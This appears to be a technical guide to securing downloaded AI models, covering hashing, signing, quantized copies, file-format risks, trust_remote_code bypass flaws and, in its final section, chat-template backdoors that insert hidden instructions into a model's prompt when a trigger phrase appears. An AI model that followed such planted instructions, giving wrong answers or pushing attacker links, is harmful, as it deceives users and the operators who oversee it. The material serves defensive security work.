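Computing a digest means reading every byte of a file, which takes a while for a large model. Kliukovkin measured how long this takes on a cloud machine with a fairly slow disk. Downloading 140 GB, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, took 37 minutes. Computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to that time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Computing it afterwards added about 20 minutes, or 53%, because the machine had to read the whole file from disk again.

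For a 14 GB model, the separate check added only 13 seconds because the file still fitted in the machine's memory. A faster disk should shorten the wait for larger models. Where possible, the downloading program should compute the digest as the data arrives to avoid this wait. Even a 20-minute delay is minor for a model that a group downloads once and uses for months.

Repeating the check before every load takes more time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with about 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. The usual hash functions process a file in order because each step depends on the previous result. Gan and Ghodsi instead split the model into blocks, hash many blocks at once on a GPU and combine the results. This hashed models up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline.

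### How model signing works

A digest can show that a file has not changed, and a digital signature adds information about who made it. The most widely supported signature format for models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format two months later.

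1. The publisher's tool computes a digest of every file, including the configuration and tokenizer files. It writes them into a manifest, a list in which each entry gives a file's path and digest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
2. The tool signs the manifest with a private key, and the publisher uploads the result as a separate file next to the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
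3. The user's tool computes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. Any altered file makes the check fail.
4. The tool checks the signature on the manifest, using the public key that belongs to the private one.
5. The tool checks that the signer is the person or organization that the user expected.

The last step, checking who signed the model, is easy to neglect. Anyone can sign a model, so an attacker's signature on the attacker's own files is valid. The user has to tell the tool whose signature to accept, and should get that identity from the model maker's website. IBM, for example, gives users of its Granite models a command that accepts only signatures by `Granite.Preview@ibm.com`.

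Publishers can sign with their company's certificates or an ordinary key pair, but then they have to guard the private key, and users need a trustworthy way to get the public one. The OMS format also supports Sigstore, an open-source signing system. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and Sigstore issues a certificate that connects the signing key to that account. It then records the signature in a public log. Gan and Ghodsi explain that the user's tool consults this log when it checks a model. Publishers can also find signatures that others have made in their name, but only if they check the log.

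A valid signature does not prevent every attack. An attacker who controls the storage site can replace a model with an older version that the same publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw, or with a different model from that publisher. Kliukovkin therefore recommends that the check also specify the model's name and, if possible, its version. The attacker could also delete the signature file, so a program that expects a signature has to refuse a model without one, rather than print a warning and continue.

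A signature does not show that a model is harmless, because a malicious publisher, or someone who has taken over an honest publisher's account, could have signed it.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA signs every model hosted in its NGC catalogue in the OMS format. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore. OpenSSF and Google have built a prototype that automatically signs models when their authors upload them to Kaggle, Google's data science site. In March 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) published guidance on signing, with maturity levels for organizations that want to adopt signing in stages.

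Hugging Face also supports an older method, in which publishers sign individual commits. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined Hugging Face repositories with at least five commits. In 2023, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and Hugging Face's site marked only 296 of those signatures as valid, or about one for every 6,800 commits. The study could not determine why the others failed because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys.

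Docker Hub, a site for container images, made signing optional, and 1.0% of its artifacts had signatures in 2023. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, required signatures and reached 97.1%. Offering a signing tool will probably not increase signing much on model hubs unless the hubs also require signatures or, as in the Kaggle prototype, add them automatically.

The figures for Hugging Face predate the OMS format. No newer rate for the hub is known, nor is the number of users who check a signature before loading a model. Kliukovkin reports that in 2026 checking signatures at download was still manual on systems that serve models. An add-on for Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines, can check a model after the download if an administrator sets it up. Kliukovkin has proposed a built-in check for KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes, but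 KServe's developers were still reviewing the design in July 2026.

### Converted models

Many people run a quantized copy of a model instead of the weights that the original maker published. A quantized copy stores each number with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Often someone else made the copy, and the original maker's signature does not cover it. Whoever made it could also have changed the chat template.

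Whoever converts a model can sign the converted copy, but the signature shows only where the copy came from. Showing that it is faithful to the original requires repeating the conversion and getting exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information to do this. The original weights and other inputs were obtainable for 148, but none of the repositories described the conversion environment, such as the compiler and its settings. The GGUF format has no field for these details.

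Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the files in a common 4-bit format. After adding a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed conversion recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. So most of the difficulty came from missing records, which the files' makers could supply. High rates are possible in conventional software, where over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, rebuild to identical bytes.

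Until makers of quantized models keep such records, a cautious user can get a quantized copy from the original model's maker, or check the signature on the original weights and quantize them themselves. Even an exact rebuild would not reveal malicious behaviour that was already in the original weights.

### Attestations and bills of materials

An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced, such as which inputs and tool were used. Liu and Tsai describe a draft standard for models, which would record digests of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions several research systems with a similar purpose. AIBoMGen writes and signs a record during training that includes the datasets and the software environment. Atlas uses secure hardware and a public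 log.

How much an attestation proves depends on who or what signs it. An attestation signed by the publisher records the publisher's own account of the process, which the user can hold the publisher to later. One signed by secure hardware is stronger evidence because the publisher cannot simply invent it, and it indicates that a particular program ran on particular inputs. Neither kind shows that the inputs were safe. The user, or a tool working for the user, still has to check that the attestation matches the downloaded file and satisfies a rule about acceptable signers and processes. There is no known count of how many public models come with an attestation or how many users check one.

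A bill of materials is an inventory that programs can read. For a model, it can list the version, licence, training datasets, base model and links to documentation. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a tool from the security organization OWASP that collects the self-reported information in each model's repository. The tool scores completeness from 0 to 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. All the bills had the basic fields that identify a model, but only 39% listed any datasets.

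These scores measure how much publishers had written down, not whether it was true, and a malicious publisher could fill in every field. Because the researchers made the bills themselves, the study does not show how many makers publish their own. For security, a bill is most useful after something has gone wrong, when an organization that has kept one for each of its systems can quickly identify which ones use the affected model.

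## Choosing a file format

Publishers often offer the same weights in several formats, and some are much safer to load than others. The risk depends mainly on how much a format can express. A format that can describe any Python object has to be able to call functions, which lets an attacker call them too, whereas with a format that can describe only arrays of numbers, an attacker has to find a bug in the program that reads the file.

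### What each format can express

The table lists the formats roughly from least to most expressive. The entries for the last five mostly follow a comparison by Digregorio and colleagues.

| Format | What a file can describe | What loading also needs | How a malicious file could do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Named arrays of numbers, short text notes | Code for the model | A bug in the reading program |
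| GGUF | Arrays, settings, tokenizer, chat template | An inference engine that knows the architecture | A bug in the reading program, or the template |
| ONNX | A graph of calculations from a fixed list of operators, with weights | A program that runs ONNX graphs | A bug in that program, or an unsafe add-on operator |
| skops | scikit-learn models made of approved object types | The user's approval of any other type | A gap in the checks, or a type the user wrongly approves |
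| Keras (`.keras`) | Layers, settings and weights, sometimes with compiled Python code | The definitions of any custom layers | Python code if safe mode is off, or a gap in the checks |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operations, with weights | TensorFlow | Ordinary TensorFlow operations |
| Pickle | Almost any Python object | The modules that the file names | Ordinary pickle instructions |

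An ONNX file can use only operators from a fixed list, such as matrix multiplication, unless the user installs a library that adds more. The developers of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, call ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing models. However, ONNX suits running a model much better than training it further, and the converter doesn't support many scikit-learn models.

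SavedModel also stores a graph, but TensorFlow has a much wider range of operations. TensorFlow's developers warn that loading an untrusted SavedModel is insecure, and researchers have used ordinary TensorFlow functions to access files and send network messages while a model ran. Kellas and colleagues note that nobody has observed a real attack through SavedModel or ONNX.

*Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's documentation for the safetensors format, marks both SavedModel and H5 as safe in a comparison table. Its writer calls the comparison personal and probably biased, and the TensorFlow developers' warning is better evidence about SavedModel. H5 (also called HDF5) is a general container for arrays and doesn't run code by itself. But Keras has used it to store complete models, which can include Python code, so the `.h5` extension doesn't show whether a file is safe to load.

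XGBoost, a library for models usually built from decision trees, can store a model as JSON with no code because its models share a fixed structure that the installed library already contains. Keras and skops also use JSON, but their JSON describes objects and functions that the library has to find and call.

### Six flaws in Keras and skops

Adding checks to an expressive format is difficult. For example, Digregorio and colleagues found six code-execution flaws in Keras and skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a safer way to store scikit-learn models. They read the security-related source code of both libraries by hand. Before their work, the public register of vulnerabilities had no entry for the `.keras` format or its safe mode, and only one for skops.

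| Library | What went wrong | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | A model's description could present a function from outside Keras as a layer, and Keras would call it | 3.9 |
| Keras | A layer could call Keras's own internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off | 3.11.3 or earlier |
| Keras | Keras ignored `safe_mode=True` for models in the older HDF5 format, without a warning | 3.11.3 |
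| skops | The library checked an object's stated type but not which part of the object the file asked for | 0.12.0 |
| skops | The library checked a function's full name but used only part of it to find the function | 0.12.0 |
| skops | When producing a model's description page, the library opened any file that was not a ZIP archive with joblib, a pickle-based tool | 0.13.0 |

The first fix in Keras restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly within Keras itself. This led to the second flaw, as the researchers showed that functions inside Keras were enough for an attack. Keras's developers responded with a narrower rule about which objects a model may use and a list of blocked functions.

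Skops checks the types in a file and lists the untrusted ones for the user to approve or reject. Two of the flaws made this list misleading. A user could approve a type as harmless as Python's integer while the file gained access to functions that run code. Careful review would not have caught this, because the dangerous part never appeared on the list.

Google's security team, which handles reports about Keras, declined to fix the HDF5 flaw. It wrote that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning a barrier that should hold against an attacker. The team believes a truly safe mode for loading such models isn't possible in Python. It also said it did not speak for Keras's developers, who did fix it.

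Keras's safe mode is worth leaving on because it blocks known attacks, but it does not make a stranger's model safe to load on a machine with credentials. It is safer to define the model in trusted code and load only the weights from the download. This helps little if the user copies the definition from the same stranger.

The fixes also protect only people who install them. Keras 3.9.0 was the most downloaded version in the three weeks after its release in March 2025, but two versions from 2023 came next, with 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. Digregorio and colleagues present these numbers only as a hint of slow adoption. A team that accepts these formats should require at least Keras 3.11.3 and skops 0.13.0.

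### How much practitioners trust safe mode

The same researchers surveyed practitioners about four short scripts that load a shared model. Two used Keras, one with safe mode off and one with it on. The other two used PyTorch, with and without its weights-only mode, which restricts what a pickle file can do. Participants rated their comfort with each script from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, the results cover only the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models.

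| Script | Mean comfort | Worried about arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only mode on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Feeling somewhat safer with safe mode on is justified, since it blocks the simplest attack. But half of the eight people who still worried were cybersecurity specialists. Among the other 44 participants, only four mentioned arbitrary code execution, which the researchers had achieved with safe mode on. Participants also underestimated the risk of pickle. Only about half worried about the PyTorch script without weights-only mode, although loading a file this way lets it call any function.

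The name "safe mode" may have contributed to the larger rise for Keras. The survey can't confirm this, because the PyTorch script with weights-only mode also required users to supply the model's code, which may have made them more cautious.

The change within this group is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras), but the sample was small and recruited through social media and direct contact, so the averages may not hold for practitioners in general. The researchers call the results indicative. The survey also measured what people said about a script rather than what they do at work. A strength of the study is that the researchers did not tell participants it was about security, since knowing this might have prompted them to mention attacks.

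Of the 53 participants, 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans its files. However, those scanners missed some of the study's test attacks.

### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Safetensors avoids the problems of Keras and skops by storing only numbers and their description. Each file contains the length of the header, then the header in JSON, then the numbers as raw bytes.

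Suppose a file contains one array, named `w`, with the numbers 1.0 and 0.5 at 32 bits each. The complete file could consist of these 72 bytes:

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 56 bytes long |
| 8–61 | `{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}` | The header |
| 62–63 | Two spaces | Optional padding, which counts as part of the header |
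| 64–67 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1.0 |
| 68–71 | `00 00 00 3F` | 0.5 |

The first row and the last two show bytes in hexadecimal, with the least significant byte first, so `38` followed by seven zero bytes means 56. In the header, `dtype` gives the type of number and `shape` gives the dimensions of the array. The `data_offsets` mark where the array begins and ends, counting from the start of the numbers rather than the start of the file. A reader can check the offsets against the type and shape, since two four-byte numbers take up eight bytes and the offsets run from 0 to 8.

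This layout has no way to specify a module to import or a function to call. The header may contain a special entry for notes, which can only be text. The arrays must fill the rest of the file without gaps or overlaps. The loader also rejects headers larger than 100 MB, so that an attacker can't overwhelm it with an enormous one.

In the file for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, one header entry describes an array of 768 numbers stored between byte offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248. That is 3,072 bytes, or four per number. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* explains how a program can request only the first eight bytes of a file from the hub and then the header. This lets a user check the names and sizes of all the arrays before downloading the weights.

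The layout also makes loading faster, because a program can directly read the arrays it needs. Hugging Face reports that loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight GPUs took 45 seconds with safetensors and about ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files.

### What the safetensors audit covered

In 2023, Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. This seems to be the only published audit of the library. Kellas and colleagues mention "independent security audits", but they cite only the report from this audit and an announcement of its results.

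*EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports that two consultants spent five days in March reviewing a single revision of the library. They read its Rust core and Python bindings, ran automated analysis tools, and generated test inputs. Among other things, they were looking for ways to run code remotely or crash the library.

The auditors of safetensors reported ten problems, none rated high severity. They rated three medium, three low and three informational, and could not determine the severity of the last. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* adds that the auditors found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution.

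One medium-severity problem was that the safetensors library accepted extra data after the last array. An attacker could append a Keras model to a safetensors file and produce a file that was valid in both formats. One program would then load harmless arrays from it while another loaded the Keras model. As a demonstration, the auditors made their PDF report also a valid ZIP archive containing four such files. The library now rejects files with extra data at the end.

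Another problem was that two programs could load different weights from the same file. If a header had two entries with the same name, the official library rejected it, but some other JSON readers silently kept the first entry and others kept the last. The documentation now forbids duplicate names, but some readers may not enforce the rule.

By the end of April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. The tenth was that the library accepts empty arrays, which it must do because PyTorch produces them. The auditors also recommended replacing JSON and adding a version number and an identifying mark at the start of each file. The format still uses a JSON header, and its published layout has neither a version number nor an identifying mark.

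The audit is good evidence for the design and for the 2023 version of the library. It did not cover later changes, the many other programs that read safetensors, or the libraries that build a working model from the arrays. Snyk, which tracks vulnerabilities in software packages, lists none for the latest version of the safetensors package. This is reassuring but doesn't replace a newer audit.

### Bugs in programs that read data

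A file with no code in it can still exploit a bug in the program that reads it. For example, a program written in a language like C may use a length given in the file without checking it, and then read or write beyond the memory it has reserved. In the worst case, an attacker can use such an error to run arbitrary code. The safetensors library is written in Rust, which prevents most of these errors, and its auditors rated the library's memory safety as strong.

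A small, simple reader also has fewer places for bugs to occur. Hugging Face's documentation compares about 400 lines of code for safetensors with 210,000 for HDF5, and cites known memory errors in HDF5. The risk from complicated readers is serious enough that OSTIF, a fund for improving open-source software, arranged an audit in early 2026 of ExecuTorch, which runs PyTorch models on phones and other devices. The audit concentrated on how ExecuTorch reads model files and handles memory.

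Files that accompany the weights can also create security risks. Large models often come as several safetensors files with a JSON index that lists which file holds each array. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-64045 · Hugging Face · Diffusers* (2026) describes a flaw in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, that let a malicious index direct the library to safetensors files outside the model's folder. Exploiting it did not run code, and the flaw received a medium severity score. Version 0.39.1 fixes it.

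These bugs make it important to keep software up to date, but they are a poor reason to prefer pickle. An attack through a safetensors file requires an unpatched bug in the victim's particular software, whereas an attack through a pickle file can use the format's ordinary instructions against any program that loads the file without restrictions.

### How common pickle still is

Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The two best counts of how many popular repositories still use pickle differ widely. Kellas and colleagues put the share at 44.9% in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, using almost the same threshold of 1,000 downloads a month.

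The samples cover different populations, so the gap between the two figures does not necessarily mean there was a steep fall in little more than a year. Kellas and colleagues included popular models of any age, even those from before the release of safetensors in September 2022, while Qin and colleagues included only new ones. In the same way, diesel cars could make up 45% of all cars on the road and 9% of new cars in the same year.

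Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 7,500 of 16,661 repositories, and the newer sample includes another 929 out of 10,023. If all the older repositories had stayed popular, pickle would still be present in roughly 32% of the combined set.

The methods also differ. Kellas and colleagues judged formats by file extension, which can be misleading. Qin and colleagues started with 10,125 files that might contain pickle and used Hugging Face's scan results where they existed. They tested the other 1,266 files, mostly by trying to load them under controlled conditions, and found that 580 did not need pickle. That is under 6% of the original files, so the difference in method probably explains only a small part of the gap.

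Kellas and colleagues applied the same method to the same kind of sample ten times over about two years. They found that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files were still rising, although the number of popular repositories also grew sharply. By the end, repositories that offered only pickle weights had over 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors had 1.7 billion.

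Someone choosing a new model can usually avoid pickle, but someone reproducing older work will often encounter it. Well-known publishers also use the format. The most popular new pickle file that Qin and colleagues found came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### Converting a pickle file

The best replacement for a pickle file is a safetensors copy from the same publisher. A user should check the repository's current revision for one, even if an older revision had only pickle, and confirm that the publisher added or accepted the safetensors file.

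If no copy exists in a safer format, the user can make one, but converting a file requires loading it once, which can run an attacker's code. The safetensors project's own conversion script loaded pickle files without restrictions when Dahlgren and colleagues examined it. The project responded by adding a warning that users have to confirm. HiddenLayer later found that Hugging Face's public conversion service loaded files in the same unsafe way.

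A careful conversion goes as follows:

1. Copy the pickle file into a disposable environment without credentials or network access.
2. Load it in PyTorch's weights-only mode and save the arrays as safetensors.
3. Reopen the new file and compare every array with the original.
4. Run the model with the old and the new weights on the same inputs and compare the outputs.
5. Copy only the safetensors file out, record its digest and discard the environment.
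6. Delete the pickle file from every folder that a program might load.

For a PyTorch file that contains only named arrays, this code carries out the second and third steps:

```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file, load_file

old = torch.load("pytorch_model.bin",
    map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
new = {name: t.clone().contiguous() for name, t in old.items()}
save_file(new, "model.safetensors", metadata={"format": "pt"})

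back = load_file("model.safetensors")
assert old.keys() == back.keys()
for name in old:
    assert old[name].dtype == back[name].dtype
    assert torch.equal(old[name], back[name])
```

The line that creates `new` gives each array its own compact copy because safetensors does not accept arrays that share memory. The comparison should be exact, since this conversion does not round anything. The comparison will fail if an array contains NaN values, which never equal themselves, so those need a separate check.

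Comparing the outputs catches misnamed arrays, which the first comparison would miss. If an array has a name that the model's code doesn't expect, the loading library may leave that part of the model with its untrained values, and the model would then give wrong answers.

Neither comparison shows that the original pickle file was harmless. If loading it ran hostile code, that code could have changed the arrays and faked the results. Only the safetensors file should therefore leave the environment, and the user should treat it like any other safetensors file from a stranger.

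Some pickle files contain objects other than arrays, such as a complete model. Safetensors can't store these objects, so the user needs the model's code from a trusted source. For a scikit-learn model, ONNX is the better choice if the user only needs predictions.

Deleting the pickle file after converting a model is easy to skip because the model already works without it. But Kellas and colleagues note that publishers often keep the pickle version, and that it can still present a risk. Transformers loads safetensors by default when both formats are available, but other programs may not. With `use_safetensors=True`, loading in Transformers fails if there are no safetensors weights, instead of falling back to pickle.

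That setting covers only the weights. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a flaw in Transformers' training code, which loaded the random number generator's state from `rng_state.pth` without restricting what the pickle could do. Resuming training from a stranger's folder could therefore run hostile code even if the weights were in safetensors. The flaw mainly affects users of PyTorch versions before 2.6.

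Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) reports that a malicious file could run code through PyTorch Image Models, a popular collection of vision models, until version 1.0.26. Teams that keep original pickle files for their records should therefore store them as encrypted archives, away from any folder that their programs search for models.

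## Dealing with repository code, configuration files and chat templates

Safetensors prevents weights from running code, but it doesn't secure the other files in a repository. A publisher can put harmless weights next to a Python file that steals credentials. A configuration entry can point the loading library to that file, and a chat template can change the model's instructions without changing the weights.

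### From a configuration entry to running code

Suppose the developers of `example-lab/translator` have invented a new kind of layer, so Transformers has no class for their model. They upload their own Python code and add this entry to `config.json`:

```json
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "configuration_translator.TranslatorConfig",
  "AutoModel": "modeling_translator.TranslatorModel"
}
```

The last line gives the model class as `TranslatorModel`, in the file `modeling_translator.py`. Loading the model then works as follows:

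1. Transformers downloads `config.json` and finds the `auto_map` entry.
2. It checks whether the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. If not, it asks for permission or stops with an error.
3. With permission, it downloads `modeling_translator.py` and any neighbouring files that this one imports.
4. Python imports the file. Every statement outside a function or class runs at once, before the model exists.
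5. Transformers builds the model from the new class, which runs more of the publisher's code, and loads the weights.

The publisher's code runs again each time the user gives the model an input. Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models*, a guide for publishers on uploading such code, advises users to review the code and its author and to pin the commit.

Setting `trust_remote_code=True` allows all of the repository's Python code to run. There is no intermediate level that would, for example, permit arithmetic but block network access. If a script keeps this setting when someone switches it to a new model, the code in that model's repository can run too.

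Many developers misunderstand the `trust_remote_code` setting. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions, bug reports and proposed code changes about it and its PyTorch counterpart. Some developers believed it only let the library read metadata. Others confused it with pinning and thought that choosing a revision also gave permission to run code.

If a configuration refers to code in a different repository from the weights, `revision` pins only the weights, so the user also has to set `code_revision` to pin the code. The serving program vLLM uses the same loading mechanism, and vLLM's *dynamic_module* lists both settings.

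PyTorch Hub downloads a GitHub repository, imports its `hubconf.py` and calls a function in it that returns the model, so every load runs the publisher's code. The `trust_repo` setting only determines whether the user has to confirm first. According to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), the default, `"check"`, asks for confirmation unless the repository is on a list of trusted ones. `True` adds the repository to that list without asking, and `False` asks for confirmation rather than blocking the load.

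PyTorch's source code also lists four trusted owners, including `pytorch` and `facebookresearch`. According to the documentation, users can request a tag or a branch, but either can later point to different code. To fix the exact revision, users can download the repository at a chosen commit and load it from the local folder.

### Custom code on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues counted how many models come with custom loading code on five hubs. They looked for a tag marking such models and for typical file names, such as those beginning with `modeling_`. They then ran three static analysers, which search source code for risky patterns without running it. The last three columns show the share of repositories with custom code in which each analyser found a risky pattern.

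| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | None |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | None |

The third column adds up to 46,097 repositories, which is given in the study as around 45,000. The number of different models is probably lower, because OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere in 2024. On Hugging Face, fewer than one repository in 50 has custom code, so a user who refuses all of it can still load most models. But new architectures often need custom code, and publishers created 4,898 repositories containing it in April 2025.

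Most of the tools' findings are code smells, patterns that suggest careless programming but don't necessarily create a weakness. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition fails. Bandit also reported 10,097 possible passwords, and 98% of CodeQL's findings were comparisons whose timing might let somebody guess a secret. Confusion over the word "token" is a more likely explanation for much of the CodeQL result than the poor security habits that Siddiq and colleagues suggest. The word means a piece of text in a language model's code, but tools that search for secrets often treat it as a login key.

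Semgrep reported 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization on Hugging Face, mostly involving pickle, and 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Bandit found 3,803 unsafe downloads from the hub. Honest developers do all of these things, but such code deserves extra attention because it is harder to review. If the code fetches another file while it runs, the reviewer has to check that file too, and its owner may change it later.

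The researchers also used a tool called YARA to search for signatures of known malware, and it found matches in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories. About 83% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format, and many others were for code that detects virtual machines. The study reports no confirmed attack among these matches. Signatures can only find malware that somebody has already described, so a new credential stealer might not match any. The study is therefore good evidence of how many models need permission to run their publisher's code, but it can't show how many publishers would abuse that permission.

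The five hubs offered little protection in October 2025. Only Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically, and none ran custom code in a comprehensive sandbox. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every contribution by hand, which is practical for 16 repositories but not for two million.

### When "false" still ran code

Leaving `trust_remote_code` at its default of `False` should stop repository code from running, but in 2026 researchers found several ways around the setting in Hugging Face's own libraries.

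The flaws in Diffusers, the image-generation library, arose because it checked for permission and loaded code in separate steps. The download function did the check. A second function then worked out which code the model needed and ran it without checking again, so any code that the download function had missed would run without permission. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes five ways this could happen, three of which another researcher had reported.

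| What the user loaded | What the check examined | What the library then ran |
|---|---|---|
| A model, with no custom pipeline requested | Whether anyone had named a custom pipeline | A file called `None.py`, because the loader turned the missing name into text |
| A model whose publisher changed it during the download | The configuration before the change | Code named in the new configuration |
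| A model from one repository with a pipeline from another | The first repository's list of files | Code from the second repository |
| A model in a local folder with a pipeline from the hub | Nothing, since there was no model to download | Code from the hub |
| A model in a local folder with its own component code | Nothing | Code from the folder |

(A pipeline is the code that connects a model's parts, such as the one that reads the prompt and the one that produces the image.)

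The second flaw was harder to exploit than the others because it depended on timing. An attacker had to change the repository within a window of about 0.3 seconds, during a first or forced download. A popular repository would give an attacker more chances, but pinning a commit removes the problem because both requests then fetch the same revision. The last two flaws show that a local copy can be riskier than a download if the library treats local files as trusted.

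Version 0.38.0, released at the end of April, fixes all five. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the developers moved the check to the function that loads all custom code. The entry appeared on 7 May, and Zaban and Shani's full account followed on 27 July. Anyone who waited for the news coverage before updating remained exposed for almost three months after the fix was released.

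In Transformers, a single configuration entry could have the same result. The library copied every entry from `config.json` into its own settings, including internal ones users shouldn't change. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for a model's attention layers. If its value looked like the name of a hub repository, Transformers downloaded that repository as a package of optimized routines and imported it. The model loaded normally and the user saw no warning.

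Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes this flaw. The company made it public on 4 June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Hugging Face had fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, ten days after Pluto Security reported it. Transformers now ignores the entry in downloaded configurations and requires permission for routines from outside an official Hugging Face account. But the release notes mentioned the security problem only briefly, and the official vulnerability record appeared 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, about 23% of weekly downloads were still of vulnerable versions.

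The sources differ on which versions the flaw affects. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security traced the vulnerable code to version 4.56.0 and found that the attack also needs the optional `kernels` package. Pluto Security's account is more convincing because it identifies the change that introduced the flaw, but requiring at least version 5.3.0 is a simpler rule.

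Pluto Security also counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in the six months before the fix. This greatly overstates the exposure, because only installations that also have the `kernels` package are vulnerable, and people downloaded `kernels` only about 1.7 million times in that period. The company replies that users with graphics processors, who are the most valuable targets, are the most likely to have the package, which may be true.

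Three related flaws in Transformers show how many parts of a library have to respect the setting:

- In version 5.2.0, the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images, read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) explains that this value replaced the user's `False`, so the attacker could give permission on the user's behalf.
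- Transformers can run custom text-generation code from a model folder. It required permission for a folder on the hub but not for one on the user's disk, until the change recorded in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*.
- Zaban and Shani found that, after a user had given permission, some functions could fetch a newer version of the code than the one current when loading began. The library printed a warning but still ran the new code. Pinning a revision prevents this.

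None of these reports describes a criminal attack that used these flaws, but they show that `trust_remote_code` works only if the library checks it at every point where it might load code. The operating system enforces isolation even if the library misses a check. When the setting is `True`, Transformers does not limit what the code can do. Leaving it at `False` is worthwhile because it blocks ordinary remote code, but the user then depends on the library having no more flaws of this kind. Users should therefore load a stranger's model in an environment without credentials or network access, even when the setting is `False`.

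### How a chat template changes a model's behaviour

Suppose an application gives a model the instruction "Answer briefly" and a user asks for a login page. The chat template, which runs for every exchange, joins these into one text, with markers that show where the instruction and the user's message begin and end. The model receives only the finished text, which doesn't show which parts came from the application and which from the template.

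In the attack studied in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, a malicious template inserts a hidden instruction into that text, ahead of the application's own instructions, when the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. Otherwise, the output is identical to that of the original template, so ordinary tests find nothing unusual. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds, and the weights stay the same.

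Tests of this attack covered 18 models from seven families, run on four inference engines. When the phrase was present and the hidden instruction was to give subtly wrong answers, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. When the instruction was to include an attacker's web address, the models did so more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, performance did not measurably change. *BadTemplate* (2026) examines the same weakness in nine language models, three of them closed.

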